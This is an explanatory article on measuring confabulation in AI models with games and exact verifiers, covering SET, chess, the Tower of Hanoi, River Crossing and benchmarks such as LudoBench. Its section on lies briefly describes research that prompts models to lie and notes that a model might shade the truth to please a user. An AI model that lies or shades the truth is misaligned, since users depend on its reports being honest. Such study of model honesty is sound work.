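# Tabletop and puzzle games with exact verifiers as tests of confabulation in AI models

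## What is confabulation, and why test for it with games?

In AI research, confabulation means a false statement that a model presents as fact, without implying that the model intends to deceive. Most papers call this hallucination. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, uses "confabulation" for "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", including output that departs from the user's input or contradicts something the model wrote earlier in the same exchange. NIST explains that a language model writes by predicting the next word or word fragment from patterns in its training text. These predictions are often true, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

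Tabletop and puzzle games let researchers detect these falsehoods without a human judge. A researcher shows a model a picture of a chessboard, a maze or a layout of cards and asks about it, and a program that holds the true position checks the answer. Suppose a model looks at a chess position and replies "the rook on d4 gives check", meaning that the rook in column d, row 4 attacks the enemy king. If that square is empty, the model has confabulated.

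Psychiatrists use "confabulation" to describe how patients, often with dementia or another severe memory disorder, fill gaps in memory with invented details and believe them. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, urged AI researchers to adopt the term, arguing that a hallucination is a perception of something absent and a language model perceives nothing. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about text models but keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition systems that transcribe words nobody spoke, since those systems start from a real signal. A model that reads pictures also starts from a signal, so "hallucination" may also suit its errors.

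Two research groups have given confabulation narrower, nearly contradictory meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked the same medical question twice might name the right drug target once and a wrong one the next time. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for errors that no rewording or change of settings corrects. If a model placed a rook on d4 in one run and left it out in the next, the error would be a confabulation under the first definition and a "semantic illusion" under the second. The broad sense suits game tests better because a program can apply it to a single answer.

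### The model and the verifier

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) treats such models as one branch of a wider family that also handles video and audio. In the usual design, one part of the model cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language part takes those numbers and the words of the question and produces the answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the picture, the question and the answer so far. The model never has to list which chess piece stands on which square. It produces a sentence about an imaginary rook by the same process as a sentence about a real one, and the two read the same.

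An exact verifier is a program that uses the rules and the true position to determine whether a claim or solution is correct. The test software stores that position, called the reference state, and draws the picture from it. In the rook example, the verifier looks up d4, finds nothing there and marks the claim false.

### Lies, hedges and weak play

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Sartre that the entry cites, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing he is elsewhere. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied by saying something true. A verifier checks only whether a statement is true,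 so it can establish that the square d4 is empty, but not whether anything inside the model represented d4 as empty when the model wrote its statement about it.

Researchers who study lying in AI models give the models a motive to lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as 1 − P(truth) and the lying rate as 1 − P(truth | lying intent), where the intent comes from an instruction or incentive to answer falsely when the model knows the true answer. An ordinary question about a chessboard carries no such incentive, so confabulation is the natural explanation for a false reply, though not a proven one.

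A wrong answer can still express uncertainty. If d4 is empty, "There may be a rook on d4, but the piece is hard to make out" is a poor answer, but it gives the reader a reason to look again. Kim and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. They audited text-model papers with the word in the title, from five conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined it that way. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate confident error from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so.

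The wording of a test can greatly change how many errors are classed as confident. When Kim and colleagues asked two fairly small open models factual questions in text, 36% of the questions the models got wrong stayed confidently wrong under every rewording. That share fell to 4% once one of the instructions invited "I don't know". Part of the drop comes from the labelling, since a single hedge under any wording removed a question from the confident group. Even so, if a game test never invites a model to abstain (by saying that the answer cannot be determined, that no solution exists or that it found none), it will probably record some confabulations that a different prompt would have prevented.

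A model can also simply be weak at the game. If it describes every chess piece correctly but then moves its queen where a pawn can take it, it has played badly without stating anything false. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) call this a planning error in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, because the model understands the world correctly but chooses a poor action. Weakness becomes confabulation when the model presents a failed result as correct. A model that can't find its way through a maze may say so. If it instead presents a route through a wall as the way out, it has given a false solution, which is an answer that the model presents as valid but the verifier rejects.

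The imaginary rook is a different kind of error, called an invented premise. This is a false claim about the pictured position or the rules that the answer then relies on. Claiming that rooks move diagonally would be another example. The reasoning from an invented premise can still be valid, as the king might be in check if there were a rook on d4.

Models sometimes describe images they were never given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on image questions in 20 categories with the images removed. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add to such questions, most models did so 90–100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination because the model makes up the situation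 as well as the details. In a game test, the equivalent is a full description of a board that nobody supplied, which is the most extreme form of an invented premise.

### A definition built on a reference world

Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper also gave a formal definition. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, turns that definition into a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, covering grid-based puzzle worlds, chess and computer-terminal tasks, all presented as text rather than images.

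The definition starts from a reference world *W*, which consists of the possible states *S*, the possible histories *H* and the rules *R* that determine which combinations of the two can occur. In chess these are positions, sequences of moves and the laws of the game. A view function *V* fixes which part of that world the model can observe when it receives an input *x*. A conflict policy *P* settles which source wins when two disagree. Given all this, a truth function *T* marks any single claim *c* as true, false or unknown. If *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in the model's output *y*, then:

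*y* hallucinates if and only if some claim *c* in *C*(*y*) has *T*(*x*, *c*) = false.

"The rook on d4 gives check" contains two claims, that a rook stands on d4 and that it attacks the enemy king. In the reference state d4 is empty, so the first claim is false, and that is enough for the verifier to reject the statement. This check doesn't require settling the long philosophical debate over whether a statement about something that doesn't exist is false or has no truth value.

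The view function can hide facts that the stored state includes, such as the history of a chess game. A picture of a chessboard shows where the pieces stand but not how they got there, and a king that has moved and come back may no longer castle (a joint move of king and rook). "White may castle" could then be false in the reference world but impossible to settle from the picture, and the right reply would be to point that out. Liu and colleagues left questions about missing information out of the chess part of *HalluWorld* because, they write, the board the model receives always fully specifies the position. A picture alone shows where every piece stands, but it can't always show whether a player may still castle.

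Suppose a user writes "my rook on d4" beneath a picture in which d4 is empty. A model that accepts the caption has made a false claim only if the conflict policy ranks the picture above the caption. *HalluWorld* deliberately includes such conflicts. Some of its chess questions add a second, one-line record of the position with two pieces swapped, and some of its grid worlds contain notice boards that contradict what the model can observe. There, the policy is that observation takes precedence.

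The formula uses only what the model writes. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling, but they accept that a model with an excellent internal representation of the board could still make false claims about it. A verdict of "false" therefore doesn't identify the cause of the error. Someone also has to decide how to divide an answer into claims, and a vague "probably" can't be scored unless the model states something checkable, such as a 70% chance.

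A rival view is that hallucination is mostly a matter of confidence. Training that grades answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing, so the remedy is to reward "I don't know". Liu and colleagues reply that this can suppress a false statement without fixing its cause. In chess, a model that declines to say what is on d4 no longer confabulates, but it still cannot read the board. Both sides seem right, and a test that records abstentions separately from false claims can show whether a model has become better at reading the board or only declines to answer more often.

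### Why photographs are harder to grade

The usual tests of visual hallucination rely on photographs, for which no program stores the correct answers. POPE, a standard test, uses questions of the form "Is there a [named object] in the image?" about 500 photographs. Its answer key comes from labels that people had attached to the photographs earlier. For *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500. Where the official answer was "yes", it was wrong for 9.3% of the questions and ambiguous for another 13.8%. The original labellers had mistaken parsley for broccoli and had not settled whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. With the key corrected, the model that had ranked first of 17 on average dropped to tenth. *DASH* (2025) reports a similar check of cases in which models had supposedly named absent objects. In 35 of them (25.5%), the object was present and the answer key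 was wrong.

Yes/no questions are easy to grade, but they test the model only on the object the question names, so they can't catch it inventing another, such as a rook that isn't on the board. Free-form answers can reveal such inventions, but then someone or something has to grade them. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, cite the cost of human annotation as a main reason for automating the grading.

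Two early benchmarks took different approaches. *HallusionBench* (2023) consists of 1,129 questions about 346 figures, which its makers built and annotated by hand. *HaloQuest*, by Wang, Bingham and colleagues, contains more than 7,700 examples, many of them questions about things the picture does not show. It uses a language model to grade free-form answers, and the model's grades had a correlation of 0.99 with those of human raters. Agreement that close makes the model's grades reasonable to use for averages, but each individual grade still depends on one model's interpretation of another model's answer.

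Even a correct answer may not show that a model used the image it was asked about. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from six visual benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average.

### What games supply and what they leave out

In a game, a program can determine the correct answer, such as whether a square is empty, without human judgment. The rules are complete and the program set up the position, so the correct label exists before the picture does. Researchers can also adjust the difficulty, from an endgame with a few pieces to a crowded middlegame, or keep the position fixed and change only what the model sees.

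Games can also supply new test material indefinitely. With procedural generation, a program creates new puzzles for each test, so the test uses instances that no one has published. Liu and colleagues take chess positions from an online puzzle collection and, by default, play 14 random legal moves before asking any questions, which moves the board away from any opening a model might have memorised.

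Tests outside games are less exact, as the terminal tasks in the same benchmark show. A program still scores the answers, but a language model wrote the questions from records of file changes and also rated whether each question had one unambiguous answer. Open-ended facts are even harder to check because no complete reference world exists for history or medicine. Liu and colleagues advise testers to settle for a bounded, dated source such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues distinguish faithfulness errors, which contradict the input, from factuality errors, which contradict established knowledge. Questions about a pictured board test almost entirely for faithfulness errors, because the only outside knowledge they require is the rules, which a tester can print in the question.

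A model asked about a maze also has no social motive to give a false answer, such as reassuring a customer or covering up its own mistake. Accuracy about boards differs from honesty, since a model that never invents a rook might still shade the truth for a user who hopes to hear good news.

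## How does a program check what a model says about a game?

In a game test, a program generates a position, draws it, sends the picture to the model with a question, extracts a claim from the model's reply and checks that claim against the stored position. The program is ordinary software, and a bug in any step can make it flag a true claim as a confabulation or accept a false one.

### From position to verdict

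*Game2Real-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles, is typical of recent designs. For each type of puzzle, a generator picks a random position within limits that the designers set, then produces the picture, the question and the correct answer from that position. Some settings change the puzzle itself, such as the number of objects or the layout of the paths, while others change only the drawing. The question states the task and the rules, and everything particular to the puzzle is in the picture, so the wording alone shouldn't give the answer away.

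The generator also has to ensure that the puzzle has the kind of answer the question assumes. Half of the possible arrangements of a sliding puzzle's tiles have no solution, so shuffling them at random would often produce an impossible puzzle. *MentisOculi* (2026), another benchmark that uses pictures, avoids this by scrambling the finished puzzle with legal moves, which a player could always reverse. A program then solves each scrambled puzzle to find the shortest solution, since even a long scramble can end up only a few moves from the finished puzzle. The generator in *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (2026) checks each problem before including it. Two quick tests reject some of the impossible problems, and a linear program (a standard method for finding quantities that satisfy a list of linear constraints) determines whether the remaining ones can be solved.

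For the remaining steps, Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, give a formal account of puzzles posed as text:

(*t*, *s*) → *x* → *ã* → *a*

A template turns the task *t* and the current position *s* into a prompt *x*, the model replies with free text *ã*, and a parser converts that text into a structured move *a*. In a picture test, *x* would include the drawing. One program, chk(*s*, *a*), then returns 1 if the rules allow move *a* in position *s*, and another, eval, scores a finished solution. Astorga and colleagues call a task auto-verifiable if both programs run in polynomial time, which roughly means that checking time stays manageable as puzzles get larger. A program can calculate the length of a delivery route through 50 cities almost instantly, even though finding the shortest such route may be very hard.

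The parser determines what counts as the model's claim, because the verifier receives only the parsed answer *a*, not the model's raw output *ã*. The parser has to treat "cards 2, 6 and 7" and "7, 2, 6" as the same answer, and it has to detect when the model has given no answer.

### What it costs to check a claim

The cheapest claims to check are those about the position, such as the rook on d4, which take a single lookup.

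Checking a claim that a move is legal also requires the rules, but it still takes only a handful of operations. If the model says that the rook on d4 can move to d8, the program has to confirm that the squares between are empty, that no piece of the same colour stands on d8 and that the move doesn't expose the player's own king.

A program usually checks a proposed solution by playing it through. For *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wrote a simulator for each of four puzzles that they posed to models as text. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. For every move, the simulator confirms that the pegs exist, that the starting peg holds a disk, that the named disk is on top and that it won't land on a smaller one. After the last move, it compares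 the result with the goal. If the solution fails, it records the first wrong move. The computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of moves. Two-player games can be harder to check, because a claim like "White mates in three" covers every reply Black could make, and the program has to try them all.

The claims that take a lot of computation to confirm are that a puzzle has no solution, that it has only one, or that a given solution is the shortest. They cover everything a player could try, so a program can't confirm them by playing through one sequence of moves. One sequence can refute them, though. For example, a single route out of a maze disproves the claim that there is no way out. Confirming such a claim takes an exhaustive search, a constraint solver (a program that uses the rules to eliminate whole groups of candidates at once) or a mathematical proof.

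*Witness* (2026), a benchmark of path-drawing puzzles, uses exhaustive search. Its program lists every path from start to goal that visits no point twice and keeps those that satisfy the puzzle's rules. From this list it can determine whether a solution exists, whether it is unique and which solution is shortest. In *Game2Real-Bench*, the amount of checking depends on the question. If a puzzle should have only one answer, the program looks for a second. If the task is to find the best solution, a solver computes the optimum for comparison.

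Exhaustive search works only when the number of possibilities is manageable. No program can follow every continuation of a crowded chess middlegame, so a tester who asks a model for the best move has to compare its answer with a strong chess engine's evaluation. The engine may play excellent chess, but it can't verify the answer exactly.

### The card game SET, worked through

SET is small enough for a program to check completely. Its 81 cards vary in four attributes: the shape, number, colour and shading of their symbols. Each attribute has three values, and every combination appears on exactly one card. Three cards form a set if each attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. Two cards with ovals and one with squiggles can't form a set, whatever their colours. Players deal 12 cards face up and race to find a set among them.

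Austin (2015) explains in *Game. SET. Line* how to turn the rule into arithmetic. If the three values of each attribute are labeled 0, 1 and 2, three cards form a set exactly when their labels for each attribute add up to a multiple of 3. For example, 1 + 1 + 1 and 0 + 1 + 2 are multiples of 3, but 0 + 0 + 1 is not. Any two cards therefore determine the third card that completes their set.

For any two cards in SET, exactly one of the remaining 79 completes a set, so a random triple is a set with probability 1/79. Twelve cards contain 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 triples, so the expected number of sets is 220/79, or about 2.8. Warne (2011) simulated ten million games in *10 million SET games simulated using “Random among available Sets”* and found an average of 2.78 sets in the opening layout.

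Austin reports an exact count by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who found that 2,284,535,476,080 of the 70,724,320,184,700 possible 12-card layouts, or 3.23%, contain no set. Simulations gave similar results: Warne's program found no set in 323,746 of its ten million opening layouts, and Norvig, in *The Odds of Finding a SET in The Card Game SET®*, found none in 3,299 of 100,000. The 220 triples in a layout overlap, so treating them as independent gives too high a figure, (78/79)^220, or about 6%.

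These figures apply only to fresh deals. When Norvig simulated whole games, about 6% of the 12-card layouts had no set, because removing a set and dealing three replacements leaves fewer sets on the table. A test that used mid-game layouts would therefore include about twice as many layouts with no set as a test that used fresh deals, and that difference alone could change the models' scores.

Each kind of claim can also be made about the card game Set. A program checks "Card 5 is green" by looking up the card, and "Cards 5, 8 and 12 form a set" by making four comparisons. Because a solution is a single move, checking that the move is legal also checks that the solution is valid. To confirm that a 12-card layout contains no set, a program tries all 220 triples. A more general claim, that any 21 cards must contain a set, covers more than 13 quintillion hands. Giuseppe Pellegrino proved an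 equivalent theorem in 1971, before the game existed. Knuth's program confirms the claim by treating hands as the same if a symmetry of the deck turns one into the other, which cuts the search to three minutes on Austin's laptop.

In *Let Them Play Set!*, the developer vnglst gave several models the layout below as text codes. Because the cards were text and the models are now old, the results only illustrate how checking works and are not evidence of how well a model sees. Each code gives, in order, the shape (O for oval, S for squiggle, D for diamond), the number, the colour (red, green or purple) and the shading (S for solid, H for hashed, O for outlined). For example, O2RS is two solid red ovals.

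| Cards | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | O2RS | O1PH | O2GS | S1GO |
| 5–8 | D3GH | S2RS | D3GO | S3GO |
| 9–12 | D3RH | O1PO | O2RH | O3GS |

The layout contains exactly five sets: 5–8–12, 2–6–7, 10–11–12, 3–4–5 and 5–6–10. Each card in the first set has three green symbols, but the three cards differ in shape and shading.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, offered six sets, and none is valid. Its first was cards 1, 6 and 11, with the explanation "ovals/squiggles/ovals (all different)", according to vnglst's transcript *Claude Sonnet 3.5*. The model read every card in its answer correctly but misapplied the rule. It labelled each attribute of each proposed set "all same" or "all different", and 13 of those 24 labels are false. In all 13, it called two matching values and one odd one "all different". The model then said it had listed every set in the layout, a claim about all 220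 triples that is also false.

The other models did better. GPT-4o found one of the five sets, DeepSeek-R1 found three, and o3-mini found all five after about four minutes. Mistral's chatbot wrote a short Python program, reproduced in vnglst's *Mistral (Le Chat, unknown model)*, that tests every triple and rejects any in which an attribute takes exactly two distinct values. This rule makes the program a complete exact verifier for the game. vnglst felt that writing a program defeated the purpose of the test, which was to see whether a model would find the sets or at least admit that it couldn't.

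### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester deals 100 layouts that each contain at least one set and asks for one set from each. A reply can be correct, a false solution or an abstention. Write *C*, *F* and *A* for the number of each, and *N* for the total. Three measures follow:

- accuracy is *C*/*N*;
- the rate of false solutions per item is *F*/*N*;
- the rate of false solutions among items not answered correctly is *F*/(*F* + *A*).

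Three invented models show how far these can diverge.

| Model | Correct | False solutions | Abstentions | Accuracy | False per item | False among items not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 9% | 90% |
| Y | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

X and Y give false solutions about equally often, but when X can't find a set it nearly always makes one up, whereas Y usually says it can't find one. Z never gives a false solution but is useless, so the rate of false solutions means little without the accuracy. For strong models, a single answer can also change the last column considerably. X's 90% is based on ten layouts, and one more abstention in place of a false solution would lower it to 80%.

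A model can give several answers in one reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave six false solutions to a single layout. A tester therefore has to say whether "per item" means the number of false solutions divided by the number of layouts, which can exceed 100%, or the share of layouts with at least one false solution. Unreadable replies need a separate category, because counting them as *F* would treat poor formatting as confabulation.

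Accuracy also needs to be compared with a chance baseline, the score that guessing would earn. On random layouts, a guessed triple has a 1 in 79 (1.3%) chance of being valid. On vnglst's layout the chance is 5/220 (2.3%), and someone who guessed six different triples would find at least one real set about 13% of the time. Guessing does far better on a yes/no question such as "Does this layout contain a set?" Nearly 97% of fresh deals contain one, so a program that always answered "yes" would be right nearly 97% of the time.

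Making a task easier can also raise the chance that a random guess is correct. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested language models of the time on generated 12-card SET boards, written as text, each with exactly one valid set. The models did badly when asked to find the set, so the researchers revealed two of its cards and asked for the third. This raised the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 220 to 1 in 10, since only ten cards were left to choose from.

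### Where exact checking goes wrong

An exact verifier checks only the claim it receives. Shojaee and colleagues extracted solutions by searching for text patterns, such as the word "moves" followed by an equals sign and a bracketed list. They removed comments from the lists and analysed only replies that followed the requested format. Free text requires some step like this, but it can discard what matters most for a test of confabulation. For example, if a model writes "I don't think this can be done" and gives no list, its reply doesn't follow the format and is excluded from the analysis.

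An unfinished list of moves creates a similar scoring problem. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a published comment on the Apple paper, cites a replication in which a model began a Tower of Hanoi solution, wrote that the pattern continues and stopped to keep its answer short. It is fair to score that reply as unsolved, but not as a false solution, because the model had said the list was incomplete. Lawsen argued that stopping early explained much of the models' apparent collapse on large puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move usually came early. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, it came at around the 40th or 50th. Their reply is convincing on this point, because stopping early can't explain an illegal move that the model wrote down.

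Many puzzles have several valid answers, so a program that checks against only one of them will mark the others wrong. *GenPuzzle* (2026) has image-generation models draw the solution to a puzzle and supplies a reference picture. According to its documentation, the reference shows only one of the possible solutions when a puzzle has several, so a program that compared a model's picture with the reference would reject other correct solutions. A program can avoid this by testing the answer against the rules or by storing every acceptable answer.

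A verifier can also check a different task from the one in the prompt. Lawsen noticed that the Apple paper's prompt for Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks, called for the minimum sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any valid sequence. A model could therefore give a longer solution, describe it as the shortest and pass. A later version of the paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

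A verifier that checks only the final answer misses false claims in the reasoning around it. A SET verifier that receives only card numbers would reject Claude 3.5 Sonnet's six triples but would not detect the 13 false labels. More seriously, it would record a success if a model named a valid set and gave a false reason for it. Liu and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if it contains any false claim, so checking only final answers undercounts hallucinations.

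Shojaee and colleagues went further than most by also extracting the complete move lists that models wrote while thinking and running them through the simulators. The simulators did not check the sentences between the lists. In one published example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports a problem in a river-crossing position that breaks no rule. The researchers annotated this as a "false violation alarm", but a program that reads only move lists would have missed the error.

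Finally, the answer key can be wrong even when the program applies the rules perfectly. vnglst's prompt gave each card as both a code and a description, and these conflict for cards 7 and 8, where the codes specify three symbols but the descriptions begin with "Two". According to the descriptions, 2–6–7 and 5–8–12 are no longer sets, and only three sets remain. A model that relied on the descriptions and reported those three would be right about what it had read but would still be marked as missing two. The same fault would occur in a picture test if the drawing program put a piece on the wrong square.

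Independent checks can catch some of these faults. *Witness* replays every stored solution in the finished game. It also audits its filters by rewriting them all from scratch, which makes a bug in the first version less likely to recur in the second.

### The River Crossing episode

In June 2025 a wrong assumption about solvability affected a widely discussed AI paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. The paper reported that the accuracy of "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, falls to near zero once a puzzle passes a certain size. The puzzles were text, and the models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

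In River Crossing, one of the four puzzles, *N* actors and their *N* agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds *k* people and can't travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the first actor's own agent is there too. The researchers set *k* = 2 for two or three pairs and *k* = 3 for anything larger, and they tested six pairs and more.

The River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat. Lawsen pointed this out in a comment dated 10 June, citing earlier mathematical work on such puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the full condition: a two-person boat can get at most three pairs across, a three-person boat at most five, and a four-person boat any number. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026)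 found the same limits when preparing its own River Crossing puzzles, and every case it tried with a four-person boat was solvable.

The Apple group could have found the problem with a search that an ordinary laptop would finish almost at once. Each person and the boat can be on either bank, so *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the number of conceivable states at 2^(2*N*+1). For six pairs that is 2^13, or 8,192. A program can start with everyone on the left bank, list each safe state it can reach in one crossing, then in two, and so on. If it runs out of new states before everyone is across, no solution exists.

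Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing of the comment, and its calculation of answer lengths contained an error, acknowledged in a later version. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that the piece was meant as "obvious satire", though Kellogg adds that the impossible puzzle was a real flaw. Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the comment as "an error-ridden joke" and argued that the Apple paper's conclusions stood, citing the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Anyone can check the comment's point about River Crossing, which is unaffected by the satirical intent or the arithmetic error.

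Lawsen overreached in claiming that models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", because the comment includes no reply in which a model did so. The models may have written out illegal crossings instead. Given the paper's filter on formatting, a reply that called the puzzle impossible and listed no moves may not have counted at all.

Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version that for six or more pairs the best boat capacity is four, which changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it less suitable for testing planning. They therefore limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They didn't say outright that the removed instances had no solution, but they argued that their main finding still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings to solve. Apple's page for *The Illusion of Thinking*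 lists the paper among its work at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzle as text with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable instances and ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved 100 pairs with a four-person boat, but it struggled with four and five pairs in a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but almost no planning, because a boat for four can repeatedly take two complete pairs across and bring one pair back. No actor ever leaves their agent, so these moves can't break the safety rule. The Apple group was therefore right that the larger boat changes the problem. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with the two-person boat, so failure at three pairs was a weakness of particular models and not of reasoning models in general.

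The discarded instances might have been the most useful ones in the experiment for studying confabulation. When no solution exists, any complete crossing that a model presents as valid is false and "this can't be done" is correct, but an accuracy score gives both answers zero.

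## Which benchmarks pose games as images, and what do they catch?

Benchmarks that pose games as images differ mainly in where their answer keys come from and which parts of a reply they score. *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) introduces LudoBench, which shows modern board games on a simulated table and uses questions written by hand. *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (Wang, Zhuang and Wu, 2025) introduces LVLM-Playground, which uses six familiar games, including chess and Sudoku. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses games in which a model has to deal with another player. In *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026), models draw a solution or pick the correct one from five pictures. *ComplexityWorld* (Pan, Li and Tang, 2026) presents puzzles as maps, boards and diagrams and accepts any answer that satisfies the rules.

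| Benchmark | Games | Image | Source of answer key | Position claims scored apart from solutions? | Unsolvable instances? | Best score reported | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LudoBench, by Peper and colleagues | Five modern board games | Rendered 3D table | People | Yes, in separate questions | No | About 76% on perception, under 13% on optimisation | 96.7% on perception, 89.1% on rules, 82.2% on optimisation |
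| LVLM-Playground, by Wang and colleagues | Tic-tac-toe, Reversi, Sudoku, Minesweeper, Gomoku, chess | Drawn board | Game program | Yes, in a separate task | None described | 55% of chess squares read correctly, 99% of Reversi squares | None reported |
| VS-Bench, by Xu and colleagues | Ten, including Hanabi and Kuhn poker | Game screenshots | Game program and recorded play | Yes, in a separate task | No | 84.9% on perception, 46.6% on prediction, 31.4 out of 100 for play | 62.7 out of 100 for play |
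| TACIT, by Medeiros | Mazes, logic grids, knots and seven other tasks | Drawn puzzle | Generator and image-checking program | No | Only as yes/no questions | None reported | None reported |
| ComplexityWorld, by Pan and colleagues | 39 puzzle settings | Drawn scene | Rule-checking program | No | No | 75.6% | None reported |

None of the five benchmarks uses photographs of a real table, so the exact position is always known. Their best scores come from models of different ages. LVLM-Playground's top models are from 2024, VS-Bench's leading model is OpenAI's o3 from spring 2025, and LudoBench's newest models are from late 2025. ComplexityWorld's top score, from the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol, is the best guide to recent ability.

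### Board games on a simulated table

LudoBench has 638 questions about Kingdomino, Carcassonne, Catan, Res Arcana and Pax Renaissance. Kingdomino's rulebook has 4 pages and about 35 rules, while the one for Pax Renaissance has 44 pages and about 247. Peper and colleagues set up each scene in Tabletop Simulator, a program in which players move virtual pieces freely, and captured it in one or more images. They left out hidden information and chance, so each question has a single correct answer that a careful reader can work out from the images and the rules.

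The questions form three tiers: perception (200 questions), rules (200) and short-horizon optimisation (238). In Kingdomino, for example, players build a kingdom from two-square terrain tiles, some with crowns. For a perception question, the model must count the crowns in the picture. For a rules question, it must calculate the kingdom's score, which requires knowing that each connected area of one terrain earns its number of squares times its number of crowns. For an optimisation question, it must pick the new tile that would add the most points.

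Nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged about 63% on perception, 36% on rules and 8% on optimisation. Students with a hobbyist's experience of board games scored 96.7%, 89.1% and 82.2%. Models often missed or miscounted small pieces partly covered by others, and they had trouble with rotated cards and with pieces on top of cards. Perception scores varied a lot between games. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 83.6% on Res Arcana, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 30% on Carcassonne in one condition.

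The perception questions seem to be readable. Each model was tested under up to three conditions, for a total of 27 combinations of model and condition. At least one of the 27 gave the right answer to more than 90% of the perception questions, though it wasn't always the same one. About half of the optimisation puzzles were not solved by any of the 27.

In the three conditions, models received no rulebook, only its text, or images of its full pages, including the diagrams and worked examples. Text helped every model, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nearly 7%. Page images helped the GPT and Claude models but lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The drop is surprising because people learn board games largely from such diagrams.

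Peper and colleagues checked GPT-4o's answers to 30 rules questions about Pax Renaissance, recording whether it cited the relevant rule and whether it answered correctly. The results suggest that its errors often do not come from failing to find the rule.

| Rulebook | Relevant rule found | Correct answers | Correct answers without the relevant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 3 |
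| Text | 22 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 2 |
| Page images | 27 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0 |

With page images, GPT-4o found the rule 27 times, more often than with text, but gave 15 correct answers, compared with 16 with text. In many of the failures, it found the rule but misread the board. The sample is too small for the one-answer difference to mean anything by itself, but the gap between rules found and correct answers with images is large.

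Rulebooks can also supply material for confabulation. Peper and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, how the blue player could win a game of Pax Renaissance in two actions. The model described three cards in front of the blue player and a blue token on a border, but none of these was there. It then gave a false solution that used the imaginary cards to declare victory. The rulebook's examples often mention the same three kingdoms as the imaginary cards, and one example has a blue token on the same border. Peper and colleagues suggest that the model may have borrowed from these examples.

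### How exact is a hand-made key?

People worked out LudoBench's answers, so it has no exact verifier. Two experts wrote the questions and answered them. Three trained students then answered independently with the rulebook at hand, and the researchers discussed every disagreement to settle the final answer. The experts' original answers matched the final key for 98.3% of perception questions, 97.4% of rules questions and 87.2% of optimisation questions. The optimisation questions were the hardest, and about 30 of their 238 answers changed.

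This procedure catches an error only when the expert and the student disagree. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 2% of the optimisation questions (0.128 × 0.178), and only the errors where they gave the same wrong answer would go undetected. But people often misread a confusing rule in the same way, and neither published error rate includes mistakes they shared, so the true number of bad answers could be higher than this estimate.

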